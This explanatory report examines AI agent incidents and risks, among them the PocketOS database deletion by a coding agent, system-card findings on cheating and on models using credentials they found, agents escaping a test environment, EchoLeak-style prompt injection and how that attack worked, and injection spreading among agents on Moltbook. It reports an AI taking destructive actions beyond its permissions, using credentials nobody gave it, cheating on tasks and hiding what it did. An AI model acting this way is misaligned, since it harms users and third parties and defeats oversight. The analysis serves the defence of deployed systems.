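The agent entered the request on a command line, which coding agents need for ordinary work, rather than using a tool made for managing Railway. A short list of approved tools therefore gives little protection if one of them can run any command.

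The next morning, customers arrived at rental offices to collect cars, but the firms had no record of their bookings. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup, and Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from calendars, confirmation emails and Stripe payment records. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reports that Railway recovered the missing data on Sunday, about two days after the deletion and within 30 minutes of its chief executive, Jake Cooper, connecting with Crane.

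Several retellings contain mistakes. Some name a different cloud provider, but the command, which PocketOS and Railway both published, went to Railway's API. Leib describes Cursor as Railway's editor, though the two are separate companies. Cyber Security News' *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026) gives the date as Friday 25 April, but 25 April was a Saturday. *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, an AI-generated summary on an OECD site, reports the data loss but leaves out the recovery.

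### The organisations involved

| Party | Part in the incident | What it could have stopped or reversed |
|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | Deployed the agent and stored the token | Could have kept the token out of the agent's reach and made its own backups |
| Cursor | Supplied the harness | Could have held the command until a person approved it |
| Anthropic | Supplied the model | Could influence the model's general conduct through training |
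| Railway | Held the database and accepted the token | Could have refused, delayed or reversed the deletion |
| Car rental firms | Lost access to recent bookings | Could only have kept their own copies of bookings |
| People renting cars | Arrived without a booking on record | Nothing |
| Stripe | Held payment records that helped rebuild bookings | Nothing |

PocketOS's newest customers were missing from the restored backup, but Stripe was still billing them. Crane expected the clean-up to take weeks, though he wrote that before Railway recovered the data.

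The agent had authority only for a job on a test system, but it could do anything the token permitted. Once the request reached Railway, only Railway could reverse it. The rental firms were in a worse position than PocketOS because they had not chosen the agent and probably did not know it existed.

Railway responded by changing its API. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic when it published *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026), a few days after the incident. Crane blamed Cursor and Railway and contacted a lawyer. He paid less attention to his own company's choices, such as leaving a powerful token where an agent could read it and having no usable backup of its own from the past three months.

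### Two accounts of the token and the backups

Crane wrote that every Railway token was "effectively root", meaning that its holder could do anything. Railway disagreed. In the company's account of the incident, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab describes four levels of access. An account token covers everything the customer has, a workspace token covers one workspace, and a project token covers one project or a single environment within it. The fourth level, OAuth, lets a user grant specific permissions to an outside app. PocketOS had an account token, the broadest kind. Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's process for creating tokens did not make the choice obvious.

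Crane's claim was too broad, but Railway's answer does not fully address his complaint. The first three levels limit where a token works, while Crane wanted to limit what it could do there. Abdelwahab mentions no ordinary token that can edit domains but cannot delete volumes. If PocketOS needed to change the domains of its live service, even a project token might have let the agent delete the live database.

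They also differ about the backups. Crane quoted a line from Railway's documentation, "wiping a volume deletes all backups", and concluded that his were gone. Railway replied that it also keeps "disaster backups" at another site, whether or not a customer has set up backups. According to Abdelwahab, the deletion made the backups look unavailable in the customer's dashboard. He does not say which copy Railway used to restore the data.

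Crane's conclusion was wrong but reasonable, since the documentation and the dashboard both supported it. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still had not told him whether recovery was possible. His post is less reliable on other points because he wrote it during the crisis. For example, he quotes Cooper's reply to his public message and later complains that Cooper had not responded publicly.

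### The agent's "confession"

Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the database. It answered that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test system, had not checked whether the two environments shared the volume, and had not read Railway's documentation. It added that it had violated every principle it had been given. Crane presented this as a written confession, and news reports repeated it.

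A language model generates such an answer like any other text, from the conversation so far. That conversation normally includes the agent's earlier commands, so the answer may describe its actions correctly. Crane could check this description against a log, which would show whether the agent had opened the documentation. The log can't show whether the agent "guessed", or why it deleted the database instead of asking for help. An angry question also makes an apology more likely, and Andon Labs' shop agents had shown the same tendency to please.

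Railway's explanation has a similar weakness. Abdelwahab writes that the agent decided deletion was a reasonable step towards fixing an unrelated problem. That fits the events, but he is inferring the agent's reason from the outcome.

The confession may overstate what the agent did wrong. The one system rule it quotes bans destructive git commands, which change or discard work in a code project, unless the user asks for them. The request to Railway was not a git command, so the rule's wording did not cover it, though a human programmer would probably have understood that the rule's purpose also applied to databases.

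### Why the written rules did not stop it

A rule in an agent's instructions cannot block a request unless a separate program checks requests against it. Railway's server received a valid token and a request that the token allowed, but it never received PocketOS's rules, so it could not apply them.

Before the incident, Anthropic had published measurements of how much such instructions help in its system card for Opus 4.6, a technical report on the model. Anthropic gave the model programming tasks that were impossible to complete honestly. It cheated on 50% of them when it had minimal instructions, and on 23% when the instructions told it to report an unreasonable task instead. The rate for the older Sonnet 4.5 fell from 53% to 20%. When Opus 4.6 operated software through a graphical interface, it frequently used unapproved workarounds even though its instructions discouraged them.

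Halving a small risk still leaves a substantial chance of an accident if an agent does enough work. Suppose an agent meets 1,000 obstacles a year and responds destructively to one in 1,000 on average. The chance of at least one destructive response is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. A rule that halves the rate cuts it to 39%. If the server refuses the request, the agent cannot cause that kind of damage with that token, however often it tries.

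The system card also contained a fairly specific warning about the model using credentials it found. Anthropic's staff had asked it to submit a code change on GitHub, a site for sharing code, without giving it a login. Instead of asking for one, it used a token that it knew belonged to another user. In another case it used a Slack token it had found to post a message from its user's account. But the same document reports that Opus 4.6 was less likely than earlier models to take directly destructive actions, and more cautious in tests that included wiping data volumes. Crane had assumed that buying the most capable model would protect him, and the card contained evidence for and against that.

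### Four safeguards, one at a time

| Safeguard | Would it have prevented the deletion? | Would it have prevented lasting loss? |
|---|---|---|
| A token limited to domain settings | Yes, if the agent found no other token | Yes, on the same condition |
| Approval before deletion | Yes, if the approver understood the request | Yes, on the same condition |
| A 48-hour delay | No, but PocketOS could have undone it | Yes, if someone noticed in time |
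| Separate backups | No | Yes, except for changes since the last copy |

If the token had permitted only changes to domains, Railway's server would have rejected the deletion. A token limited to the staging environment should also have prevented it, provided that the volume belonged only to production. Neither restriction depends on the model's judgement or on a person paying attention. However, an agent that is refused may look for another token, as Anthropic's staff had seen. A company therefore also has to keep powerful tokens out of the files an agent can read.

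Railway's newer connection for agents removes the need for such files. The user logs in through a browser and chooses which projects the agent can reach, and the tokens expire quickly. Abdelwahab claims that its fixed set of tools makes it impossible for an agent to "go rogue". That claim is too strong, because an agent can still misuse a tool it has permission to use.

Cursor's harness could have paused the deletion command until a programmer approved it. Cursor advertises guardrails against destructive commands, but Crane does not report which approval settings PocketOS used. A programmer who knew that the agent was working on the test system might well have approved the command anyway, because it contained the word `volumeDelete` and a string of letters and digits, with nothing to show that the volume held live data.

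Railway was in a better position to ask for confirmation, since it knew which environment the volume belonged to. Crane proposed that a customer should have to type the volume's name, or confirm by text message or email. An agent that can look up the name could also type it, but a message to someone's phone would stop the agent as long as it could not read the message. Many companies, however, use unattended programs to create and delete test databases, and these would stop working if a person had to confirm every deletion. Railway could avoid most of this disruption by requiring confirmation only for production volumes.

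Railway already waited 48 hours before erasing a volume that a customer deleted through the dashboard, but it erased the volume immediately if the request came through the API. The agent had used an older route that lacked the delay. After the incident, Railway extended the delay to the API and to backups.

With the 48-hour delay in place, PocketOS might still have had an interruption, but probably a short one, because Crane contacted Railway within ten minutes of the deletion and could have cancelled it himself. A company that noticed more slowly might not cancel in time. If an agent deleted a volume at 4 p.m. on a Friday, for example, the delay would end on Sunday afternoon, before most offices reopen.

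**Separate backups.** A nightly copy with another company would have limited PocketOS's loss to at most a day's bookings, provided the agent had no access to the account holding it. Railway's disaster backups were physically separate and would have survived a failure of the main site, but customers could not see them or restore from them without Railway's help.

In a later post on Railway's support forum, *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, the user docrocket-mad cited the PocketOS case and asked Railway to check its disaster backups for a children's science education business. The command in the title deletes tables inside a database but leaves the disk in place, so a delay on deleting volumes does not protect against it. The business needed a backup and had to ask Railway to look for one.

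### A Swedish television season

A similar story came from Sweden in October 2026, but the agent's involvement is disputed. *TV4 skjuter upp premiär* (Örn, 2026) summarises a report in the newspaper Aftonbladet, whose sources claimed that a production company had given an AI agent access to a server and that the agent had deleted the finished season of the reality show *The Challenge Sverige* about a month before its premiere.

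The broadcaster, TV4, denied this. Landymore (2026), in *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show*, quotes its programme director as blaming human error and a failed backup. He notes that her first comments ruled out an agent acting independently but did not quite rule out any use of AI. Priestley (2026), in *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*, later reported that TV4's investigation had found no AI involvement. TV4 has an interest in how the story looks, and Aftonbladet's sources were anonymous, so the case is poor evidence about agents.

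The TV4 case is better evidence about backups. The editors still had the raw footage, much as PocketOS still had Stripe's records, but they had to cut the season again, and TV4 moved the premiere to 2027. A working backup would have spared them most of that work, whether a person or an agent had deleted the files.

### How often agents overstep

The PocketOS incident shows that an agent can destroy another company's data without an attacker, but one incident can't show how often this happens. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue by the AI evaluation group METR, lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against a user's intentions. In 25 of them, the agent also deceived someone to some degree. The catalogue doesn't measure frequency either. METR chose the most interesting cases from its own tests, and 21 others come from Anthropic's system cards, so a developer that publishes more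 appears more often.

Tests with a fixed set of tasks can measure how often agents misbehave. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to measure how often agents cheat in 25 scenarios. Cheating includes both crossing a boundary to finish a task and fooling the scoring system. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in shared storage. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

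The rates ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1% of runs, but the test had only 25 scenarios, so the model's true rate could plausibly be between 1.2% and 7.8%. Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself, though it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

These figures do not apply directly to ordinary work, because the scenarios are meant to give agents an opportunity to cheat. Suppose a company gives an agent 2,000 tasks a month, and one in 20 presents a similar opportunity. An agent that cheats in 4.1% of such tasks would do so about four times a month, compared with about once for the best model and 63 times for the worst. Most of those cases would probably do little harm, unless the agent could reach something as valuable as a production database.

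Newer models seem to behave better in the ways most relevant to PocketOS. In April 2026 Anthropic published results from a test in which a model had to finish a difficult job on a simulated live system, under time pressure and with nobody to consult. Claude Mythos Preview took destructive actions in 0.3% of cases, a clear improvement on Opus 4.6 and other earlier models. In November Anthropic also examined whether its models would use credentials that nobody had given them. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* that Claude Mythos 5.2 was less likely to break out of its test environment. Both results come from the models' developer and from artificial settings, so they are better evidence of a trend than of how often such behaviour would occur at a particular company.

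Serious cases have continued alongside these improvements. Faisal reports that in July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped from a supposedly offline environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages while looking for ways to deceive the test's automatic scorer. Hugging Face had to deal with the attack even though it had no part in setting the agents' task.

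METR found that none of the agents in its catalogue had effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence, so routine monitoring could have caught every case. But detection helps only if someone can still reverse the action. Under Railway's old rules, PocketOS could not have cancelled the deletion even if an alert had come one minute after it, whereas the 48-hour delay would have left almost two days to do so.

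## Drift and EchoLeak: outsiders use an agent's access

The PocketOS deletion involved no attacker, but outsiders can also exploit the access a company gives an AI product. In August 2025, attackers used access tokens stolen from Drift, a sales chat product, to copy data that its customers kept with other suppliers. The AI played no part in the theft. Earlier that year, security researchers had found a flaw, which they called EchoLeak, that let an outsider extract internal data from Microsoft 365 Copilot by sending an employee an email. A company can cancel a stolen token, but it is much harder to stop a language model from following instructions in the text it reads.

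### The Drift token theft

Companies put Drift's chat assistant on their websites to talk to potential buyers. To look up those buyers, Drift needs access to the companies' accounts at Salesforce, which stores their customer records. The companies granted this access through OAuth, and Drift kept the resulting tokens, so its owner, Salesloft, held tokens for hundreds of companies' accounts.

The dates of the thefts come from *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a report by Google investigators. Infosecurity Magazine's *Salesloft* quotes Salesloft's account of the preceding months.

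| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| March to June | Attackers enter Salesloft's GitHub account, download code, add a guest user and explore the company's systems |
| Not disclosed | They enter Drift's cloud account at Amazon and take customers' tokens |
| 8 to 18 August | They copy data from customers' Salesforce accounts |
| 9 August | They read email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts |
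| 20 August | Salesloft and Salesforce revoke Drift's tokens, and Salesforce removes Drift from its app store |
| 28 August | Google announces that the attackers also had tokens for Drift's email connection, which it has revoked |

Human attackers chose every step of the Drift attack. Enterprise Security Tech's *Google Warns of Massive Salesforce Data Heist via Salesloft Drift Integration* reports that they used a tool written in Python. The queries that Google published went straight to Salesforce, so the attackers didn't have to trick Drift's chat assistant. Salesforce's servers received valid tokens, as Railway's server had in the PocketOS case, and answered the queries.

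Google's investigators knew of more than 700 organisations that might be affected. By September, The Hacker News (2025) had counted only 22 that had confirmed it. The true number is probably between the two, because the larger figure probably includes companies whose tokens the attackers never used, and the smaller one leaves out any company that did not disclose it was affected. Cyber Daily names Cloudflare and Zscaler, which both sell security services, among those affected. Google itself was not a Drift customer. The mailboxes belonged to customers who had connected them to Drift.

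### What the attackers took

The attackers copied records of accounts, users, sales opportunities and support cases. They then searched the copies for passwords, Amazon access keys and tokens for Snowflake, a data storage service. Larsen and colleagues believe these credentials were the main goal. People asking for help often paste configuration files or logs containing passwords into support cases.

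Cloudflare reported that the attackers had taken the text of its support cases. When it searched the same text, it found 104 access tokens for its own service. It replaced them all and saw no sign that anyone had misused them. The law firm MWE's client alert, *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*, adds that some affected companies expected the attackers to use the stolen contact details in later attacks.

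Revoking the tokens ended the attackers' access to Salesforce, but they still had the data they had taken. Each affected company had to search its own records for credentials, replace them and warn its customers. The attackers had deleted the query jobs they ran, but the logs survived, so the companies could find out which data they had lost.

Salesloft could have prevented the theft by protecting the tokens better. CyberScoop noted in September that the company had still not explained how the attackers got into its GitHub account. Customers could also have protected themselves. Okta, which sells login software, reported that someone had tried to use a stolen Drift token on its Salesforce account but failed because the account accepted connections only from approved network addresses. Tokens that expired sooner and gave less access would also have helped, though a thief with continued access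 to a company's token store could take the new ones too.

### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions from the emails and files they are allowed to read. In January 2025 Aim Labs, part of Aim Security, found that an outsider could use this access against the employee, and told Microsoft privately. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs what happened.

The outsider sends the employee an email that looks like ordinary business correspondence. When the employee later asks Copilot a work question, Copilot retrieves the email along with internal documents, and the model treats part of the email as an instruction. It puts confidential details in its answer in a form that sends them to the outsider's server when the answer is displayed. The employee doesn't have to open the email or click on anything. Microsoft screened incoming text for planted instructions, removed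 outside links from answers and restricted which sites the page could contact, but the researchers got past all three defences.

No customer is known to have been harmed. Microsoft fixed the flaw in May, before it was made public on 11 June, and reported no evidence that attackers had used it. The fix was on Microsoft's own servers, so customers did not have to install anything. The exploit was a demonstration by researchers, although *EchoLeak*'s subtitle calls it the first real-world exploit of its kind. Johann Rehberger had already demonstrated prompt injection against commercial products in 2024. Microsoft rated the flaw's severity, an estimate of the damage it could do, at 9.3 out of 10, while the US government's vulnerability database gave it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026).

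The same paper describes ShadowLeak, a similar flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research agent, which can browse the web and read a user's Gmail. A planted email could lead the agent to send data from the inbox to an outside web address. Because the request came from OpenAI's computers, the user's employer might have seen nothing unusual on its own network. OpenAI fixed the flaw in August 2025, and again there is no public evidence of victims.

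In both cases the customer depended on the vendor for the fix, as PocketOS had depended on Railway. A company using Copilot could not have repaired the filters itself, but it could have switched the product off.

### Instructions and data in one stream

Prompt injection works because a language model receives the developer's rules, the employee's question and the outsider's email as one sequence of text, and has to infer which parts to act on. Older software often avoids this problem. A program that looks up a customer in a database can send the command and the customer's name separately, so the database never runs the name as a command. Reddy and Gujral point out that a strict format cannot protect a model in the same way, because ordinary language has no fixed format to check.

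The model cannot ignore every instruction from outside either. If a supplier's email says "please quote order number 4417 in your reply", the employee probably wants the agent to do so. Whether to follow an instruction depends on what the employee would want, and an attacker can write a request that looks just as routine.

Reddy and Gujral suggest wrapping outside text in labels and telling the model never to obey anything between them. *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026) tested spotlighting, a defence of this type, against attacks that tamper with the agent's task.

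| Model | Attacks that succeeded, no defence | Attacks that succeeded, with spotlighting |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11.1% | 8.1% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 17.4% | 17.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 20.6% | 18.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 23.2% | 22.1% |

Spotlighting did not make any of these models worse at ordinary tasks, so there is little reason not to use it. But the labels are only text that the model has to interpret, and most of the attacks that worked without them still worked with them.

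### Private data, untrusted text and a way out

EchoLeak was made possible by a combination that security researcher Simon Willison calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send information out (Fortune, 2026). An attacker needs all three to steal data, because the untrusted content lets the attacker reach the model and the private data can't leave without a way out.

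Removing any one of them would prevent this kind of theft, but companies usually want all three. Suppose an agent handles invoices from suppliers.

| What the company removes | What the agent can no longer do |
|---|---|
| Private data | Compare the invoice with the order and the agreed price |
| Text from outsiders | Read the invoice |
| A way to send information out | Answer the supplier or look something up on the web |

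Microsoft reportedly gave customers an option to exclude outside emails from what Copilot can use. If this option is on, an employee who asks what a supplier said about a late delivery will get an incomplete answer or none.

The company could instead split the job between two programs. One reads the invoice and passes on only a supplier number, an order number and an amount. The other can see the company's records but never reads the supplier's words. An attacker can still enter a false amount, but can't pass instructions to the second program because it receives only numbers. The second program will also miss harmless information, such as a note saying that half the goods will arrive next week. Reid and colleagues describe a related method for outgoing messages, in which the agent writes placeholders instead of details such as a customer's name or date of birth. Separate software then fills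 in only the details that the recipient is allowed to have. This method works well for standard letters but badly for work that depends on the details, such as judging a complaint.

The ways an agent can send information out are also easy to miss. Copilot could not send an email by itself, but displaying an answer was enough to leak information. Web browsing brings information in, but the addresses an agent visits can also carry information out. Even an agent that cannot send information out can do damage inside the company if a planted instruction leads it to approve a payment or delete a file.

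### How often attacks succeed

In March and April 2025, Gray Swan ran a public competition in which almost 2,000 people tried to get AI agents to break their rules, for $171,800 in prizes. The agents ran on 22 models in 44 scenarios with simulated tools. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou and colleagues, 2025) reports that more than 62,000 of the 1.8 million attempts succeeded, or about 3.4%, and that participants eventually succeeded against every model. Instructions planted in material that the agent read worked in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% when participants addressed the agent directly. A session could contain several attempts, so neither figure is the chance that a single attempt works.

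*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a later competition that tested only planted instructions. Its 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. An attempt usually counted as a success only if the agent took the harmful action and its final answer gave no sign of it. Software checked what the agents did, and a language model judged whether their answers hid it. In one scenario, a user asks an agent to check for urgent emails. A successful attack makes the agent mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary.

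Of all the attempts, 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. The rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A company whose agent met one such attack a day could expect about two successful attacks a year at the lower rate and 31 at the higher. A model's general ability was a weak predictor of its resistance, so a buyer can't assume that the most capable model is the safest.

Dziemian and colleagues regard their rates as an upper bound for attacks with a single message, because participants could see the agent's conversation and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. Real outsiders rarely know that much. But the averages also include many clumsy attempts. The attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time when the researchers reran them against each of the other models. Someone who starts with a proven attack therefore has much better odds than average.

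Attackers can also keep trying, and several published results show how much this matters. The figures for Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, those for Opus 4.6 from VentureBeat, those for Mythos Preview from *Prompt Injection Robustness* (a summary of Anthropic's results), and those for the last two models from TechFeed.

| Model | Test | One attempt | Repeated attempts |
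|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan benchmark, late 2025 | 4.7% | 63% after 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating software on a screen, no extra safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Benchmark built from the 2025 competition | 0.1% | Near zero after 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Newer benchmark, 28 scenarios | 0.5% | 5.5% after 15 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Newer benchmark, 28 scenarios | 0.2% | 2.0% after 15 |

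If each attempt on Opus 4.5 had an independent 4.7% chance of success, at least one of 100 attempts would succeed about 99% of the time (1 − 0.953¹⁰⁰). The measured rate was 63%, which suggests that the model resisted some attacks however often they were repeated. Opus 4.6's results varied greatly with the setting, and in a restricted coding environment it withstood all 200 attempts.

Models became more resistant to prompt injection during 2026. Anthropic retired the older benchmark because its models almost never failed it any more, and developed the newer one with Gray Swan and the British and American governments' AI testing institutes. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded in 129 scenarios in which Opus 5 controlled a web browser with Anthropic's own software around it. Anthropic later found that Claude Mythos 5.1 was even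 more robust on the newer benchmark. But the browser test was small enough that Opus 5's true failure rate could still be around 2%, and OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that there may never be a complete solution to prompt injection.

Tests by other researchers show worse results. In *INFUSE* (October 2026), attacks compromised an average of 19.6% of runs across the models tested. No model refused openly in more than 1% of runs, so a company can't rely on refusals to detect attacks. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) hid instructions in invented technical documents that models had to turn into compliance paperwork. The attacks succeeded 10.7% of the time against Claude Sonnet 5 and 89.7% of the time against Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. Sonnet 5 almost never obeyed a plain command to drop its instructions, and its failures came mostly from other kinds of attack.

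These rates come from different attacks and different definitions of success, so Sonnet 5's 10.7% does not mean it is 50 times as vulnerable as Opus 5. They do show that the choice of model makes a large difference. A company that picks a small, cheap model to read outside documents gives up much of the protection that newer models offer.

### Moltbook and the 506 attempts

Attackers can reach many more agents when agents read one another's writing. Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents, opened in January 2026, and most of its users run on OpenClaw. Tenable, a security company, found that they read posts every four hours. Many also have access to their owners' email and files, so the same agent can see private data, read text from strangers and publish posts.

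*Risk Assessment Report Moltbook Platform & Moltbot Ecosystem* (2026), by Michael Riegler and Sushant Gautam of the Norwegian research institute Simula, examined 19,802 posts from 72 hours at the end of January. It found that 506 of them, or 2.6%, contained instructions aimed at the agents reading them. Many were petty. One account wrote 60 of them, nearly all identical, asking readers to upvote its posts and follow certain accounts.

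Riegler and Gautam counted 506 posts that attempted an attack, but not how many agents complied, so their data cannot show whether any attack worked. A count of posts does not support their conclusion that manipulation between agents is "both effective and scalable", or their suggestion that the site's silent accounts could be a dormant network waiting for such commands.

Larger samples change the picture somewhat. In *When Agents Talk*, 10a Labs (2026) classified 228,684 posts from 17 days and labelled 18.28% of them harmful, but most of those were insults or manipulative rhetoric. Only 1.48% were explicitly malicious, such as attempts to obtain passwords or get agents to install untrusted software. *Measuring AI-to-AI Prompt Injection in the Wild* covered 137,014 items. One account produced 27% of the injections in an early three-day sample but only 3.1% in the full data, so a few days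 of posts may not represent the whole site.

People were behind much of this activity. Owners write the files that set an agent's personality and posting rules, and anyone can use an ordinary program to post through an agent's account. 10a Labs traced two spam campaigns, one of which reached about 5,000 posts in a minute. Reid and colleagues cite researchers who could identify only about 17,000 people behind more than 1.5 million agents, or roughly 88 agents per person, so an agent that treats agreement among many accounts as evidence may be relying on the claims of one person.

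### How compromise spreads between organisations

On such a site, one agent's output becomes another's input, and the Institute for Security and Technology's *Lessons from Moltbook* warns that a single injection could spread through the whole network. Suppose *m* agents read what a compromised agent posts, and each has probability *p* of obeying the planted text and posting it again. Each compromised agent then compromises *m* × *p* others on average, so the attack grows if *m* × *p* is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1.

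If *p* is 0.2%, the rate for Opus 5 in the tests above, the attack needs more than 500 readers per post to keep growing. If *p* is 8.5%, the rate for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 12 readers are enough. Those tests measured other actions, so the thresholds are only illustrative. But they suggest that a public feed with thousands of readers is far more dangerous than a purchasing agent that deals with five suppliers, where *p* would have to exceed 20% for the attack to grow. Agents that run on the same model may also fail together. In the later Gray Swan competition, one template worked with minor changes in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models.

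A planted instruction may keep affecting an agent even after the post that contained it is deleted. Irregular's *Lessons from Moltbook and OpenClaw* explains that if the instruction alters the file the agent consults at each check-in, the agent will afterwards treat the attacker's text as its owner's wishes.

An attack can also spread between companies whose agents never interact directly. In a hypothetical example from Reid and colleagues, many agents get market data from the same public server. An attacker gains control of it and adds instructions to otherwise correct answers. Some agents obey the instructions, while others include them in a summary that goes to a partner's agent. Within hours, the text has reached dozens of organisations that have no business with one another. Poisoned tool descriptions have worked well against agents in experiments, and Reid and colleagues report confirmed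 real incidents involving the add-on "skills" that agents download. They recommend that publishers sign their tools so that an agent can check where a tool came from. A signature would expose a forged update, but not a harmful one from a publisher whose systems an attacker controls.

Drift remains the better-documented case of spread between organisations, and it required no prompt injection. The attackers moved from Salesloft's GitHub account to its customers' records at Salesforce, where they found credentials belonging to the customers' own customers. Salesloft and Salesforce could stop most of this in a day because they knew which tokens to revoke. A planted instruction can't be revoked the way a token can, because it has no issuer. If one had spread widely on Moltbook, the site could have deleted the posts, but each owner would still have had to search their agent's files for copies.

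## Amazon v. Perplexity: who acts when an agent enters another company's site

The attackers who stole Drift's tokens had nobody's permission to use them. Amazon's dispute with Perplexity, an AI search company, is harder to judge because customers gave permission but Amazon refused it. Perplexity makes a web browser called Comet, whose assistant can shop in a user's Amazon account. Amazon told Perplexity to keep the assistant out, and sued in November 2025 after Perplexity ignored the demand. The courts have had to decide who enters Amazon's computers when the assistant clicks a button on Amazon's site.

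### From the customer's screen to Perplexity's servers and back

A customer can have the assistant search for a product, compare prices and place the order, using the address and payment details already stored in the account. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, describes the route that the information takes:

1. The customer asks the assistant to find something on Amazon.
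2. The browser on the customer's computer requests a page from Amazon and displays it.
3. The assistant takes a screenshot and sends it to Perplexity's servers.
4. Those servers send back instructions on where to go next.
5. The browser follows the instructions, and the next request goes to Amazon from the customer's computer.

Perplexity's servers work out each step, but on the evidence before the appeals court, they never contacted Amazon's servers directly. Amazon receives requests from the customer's computer, under the customer's login.

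Browsers normally send each site a user-agent string, a line of text that names the browser. PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace* reports Amazon's allegation that Perplexity's Comet browser sent the same string as Google Chrome. Amazon's terms require AI agents to identify themselves and to stay in the public parts of the site, according to the law firm Cooley's alert *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026). Amazon found another way to recognise Comet and blocked it. Perplexity then allegedly released an update to get round the block, according to IAPP's *Amazon Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability*.

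The customer could stop the assistant at any time and return an unwanted purchase through Amazon's usual process. Perplexity could have made Comet identify itself. Amazon could close the account of anyone who used the assistant, but it would lose a customer each time.

### The March injunction and the need for two permissions

On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney, of the federal district court in San Francisco, granted Amazon a preliminary injunction against Perplexity. A court can make this temporary order before trial if, among other things, the party requesting it will probably win. Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and on a similar California law. The federal law forbids intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation and obtaining information from it, and it lets a company sue if it lost at least $5,000 within a year.

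The customers had consented, but Chesney held that their consent was not enough once Amazon had expressly refused. She relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, a 2016 decision by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Power ran a website that brought people's social media accounts together. Its users let it into their Facebook accounts, and it kept accessing them after Facebook told it to stop. The Ninth Circuit held that Power needed permission both from the users, who controlled their own data, and from Facebook, which stored the data on its servers.

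The court compared Power to someone who goes to a bank to fetch a friend's jewellery from a safe deposit box and brings a shotgun. The friend's key opens the box, but the bank can still refuse to let the visitor into the building. By the same reasoning, Amazon's customers can let an assistant use their accounts, but Amazon decides whether the assistant may enter its site.

Chesney's order barred Perplexity from using AI agents in Amazon's protected systems and told it to delete the customer data they had collected there. Perplexity appealed the next day, and the Ninth Circuit put the order on hold on 17 March, the day it was due to start (Bloomberg Law, *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now*, 2026). The order never took effect, so Rijo is mistaken in saying that the injunction "had kept" Comet out of Amazon accounts.

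### The August ruling and the meaning of access

On 4 August, three Ninth Circuit judges cancelled the injunction. They concluded that Perplexity had probably not accessed Amazon's computers, so they did not decide whose permission counts.

SCC Online's *AI assistant or user?* (2026) explains the court's reasoning. The federal law punishes "whoever" accesses a computer, which the judges took to mean a person. The legal definition of a person includes companies but not software, so Perplexity could count as the one accessing Amazon's computers, but its assistant could not. However, in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court had described access as entering a computer system or a part of one, and Perplexity had only received screenshots and sent instructions. The judges concluded that the customer entered Amazon's computers, using the assistant as a tool.

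The judges also had to explain why *Power Ventures* did not decide the case. The court there had assumed without discussion that Power accessed Facebook, and most of its analysis concerned permission. Power's own systems had also triggered messages on Facebook's platform. The judges also considered *Meta v. BrandTotal*, a 2022 case in which a browser extension collected data that Facebook had already sent to users. Comet's assistant does more than collect data, but in both cases the company's servers did not contact the site. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder?* (2026) treats this lack of contact as the decisive fact.

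The same law carries criminal penalties, and courts interpret ambiguous criminal statutes in favour of the accused. The judges worried that Amazon's reading could expose ordinary shoppers to prosecution for helping Perplexity gain unauthorised access. They rejected the claim under California law for much the same reason as the federal one. California defines access more broadly, but liability there still depends on which person accessed the computer or caused the access.

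Amazon's evidence of harm did not persuade the judges either. Amazon had argued that the assistant might miss the best price or product and so make shopping on Amazon worse. The judges thought customers would blame the assistant they had chosen, and they found the evidence of security risks limited.

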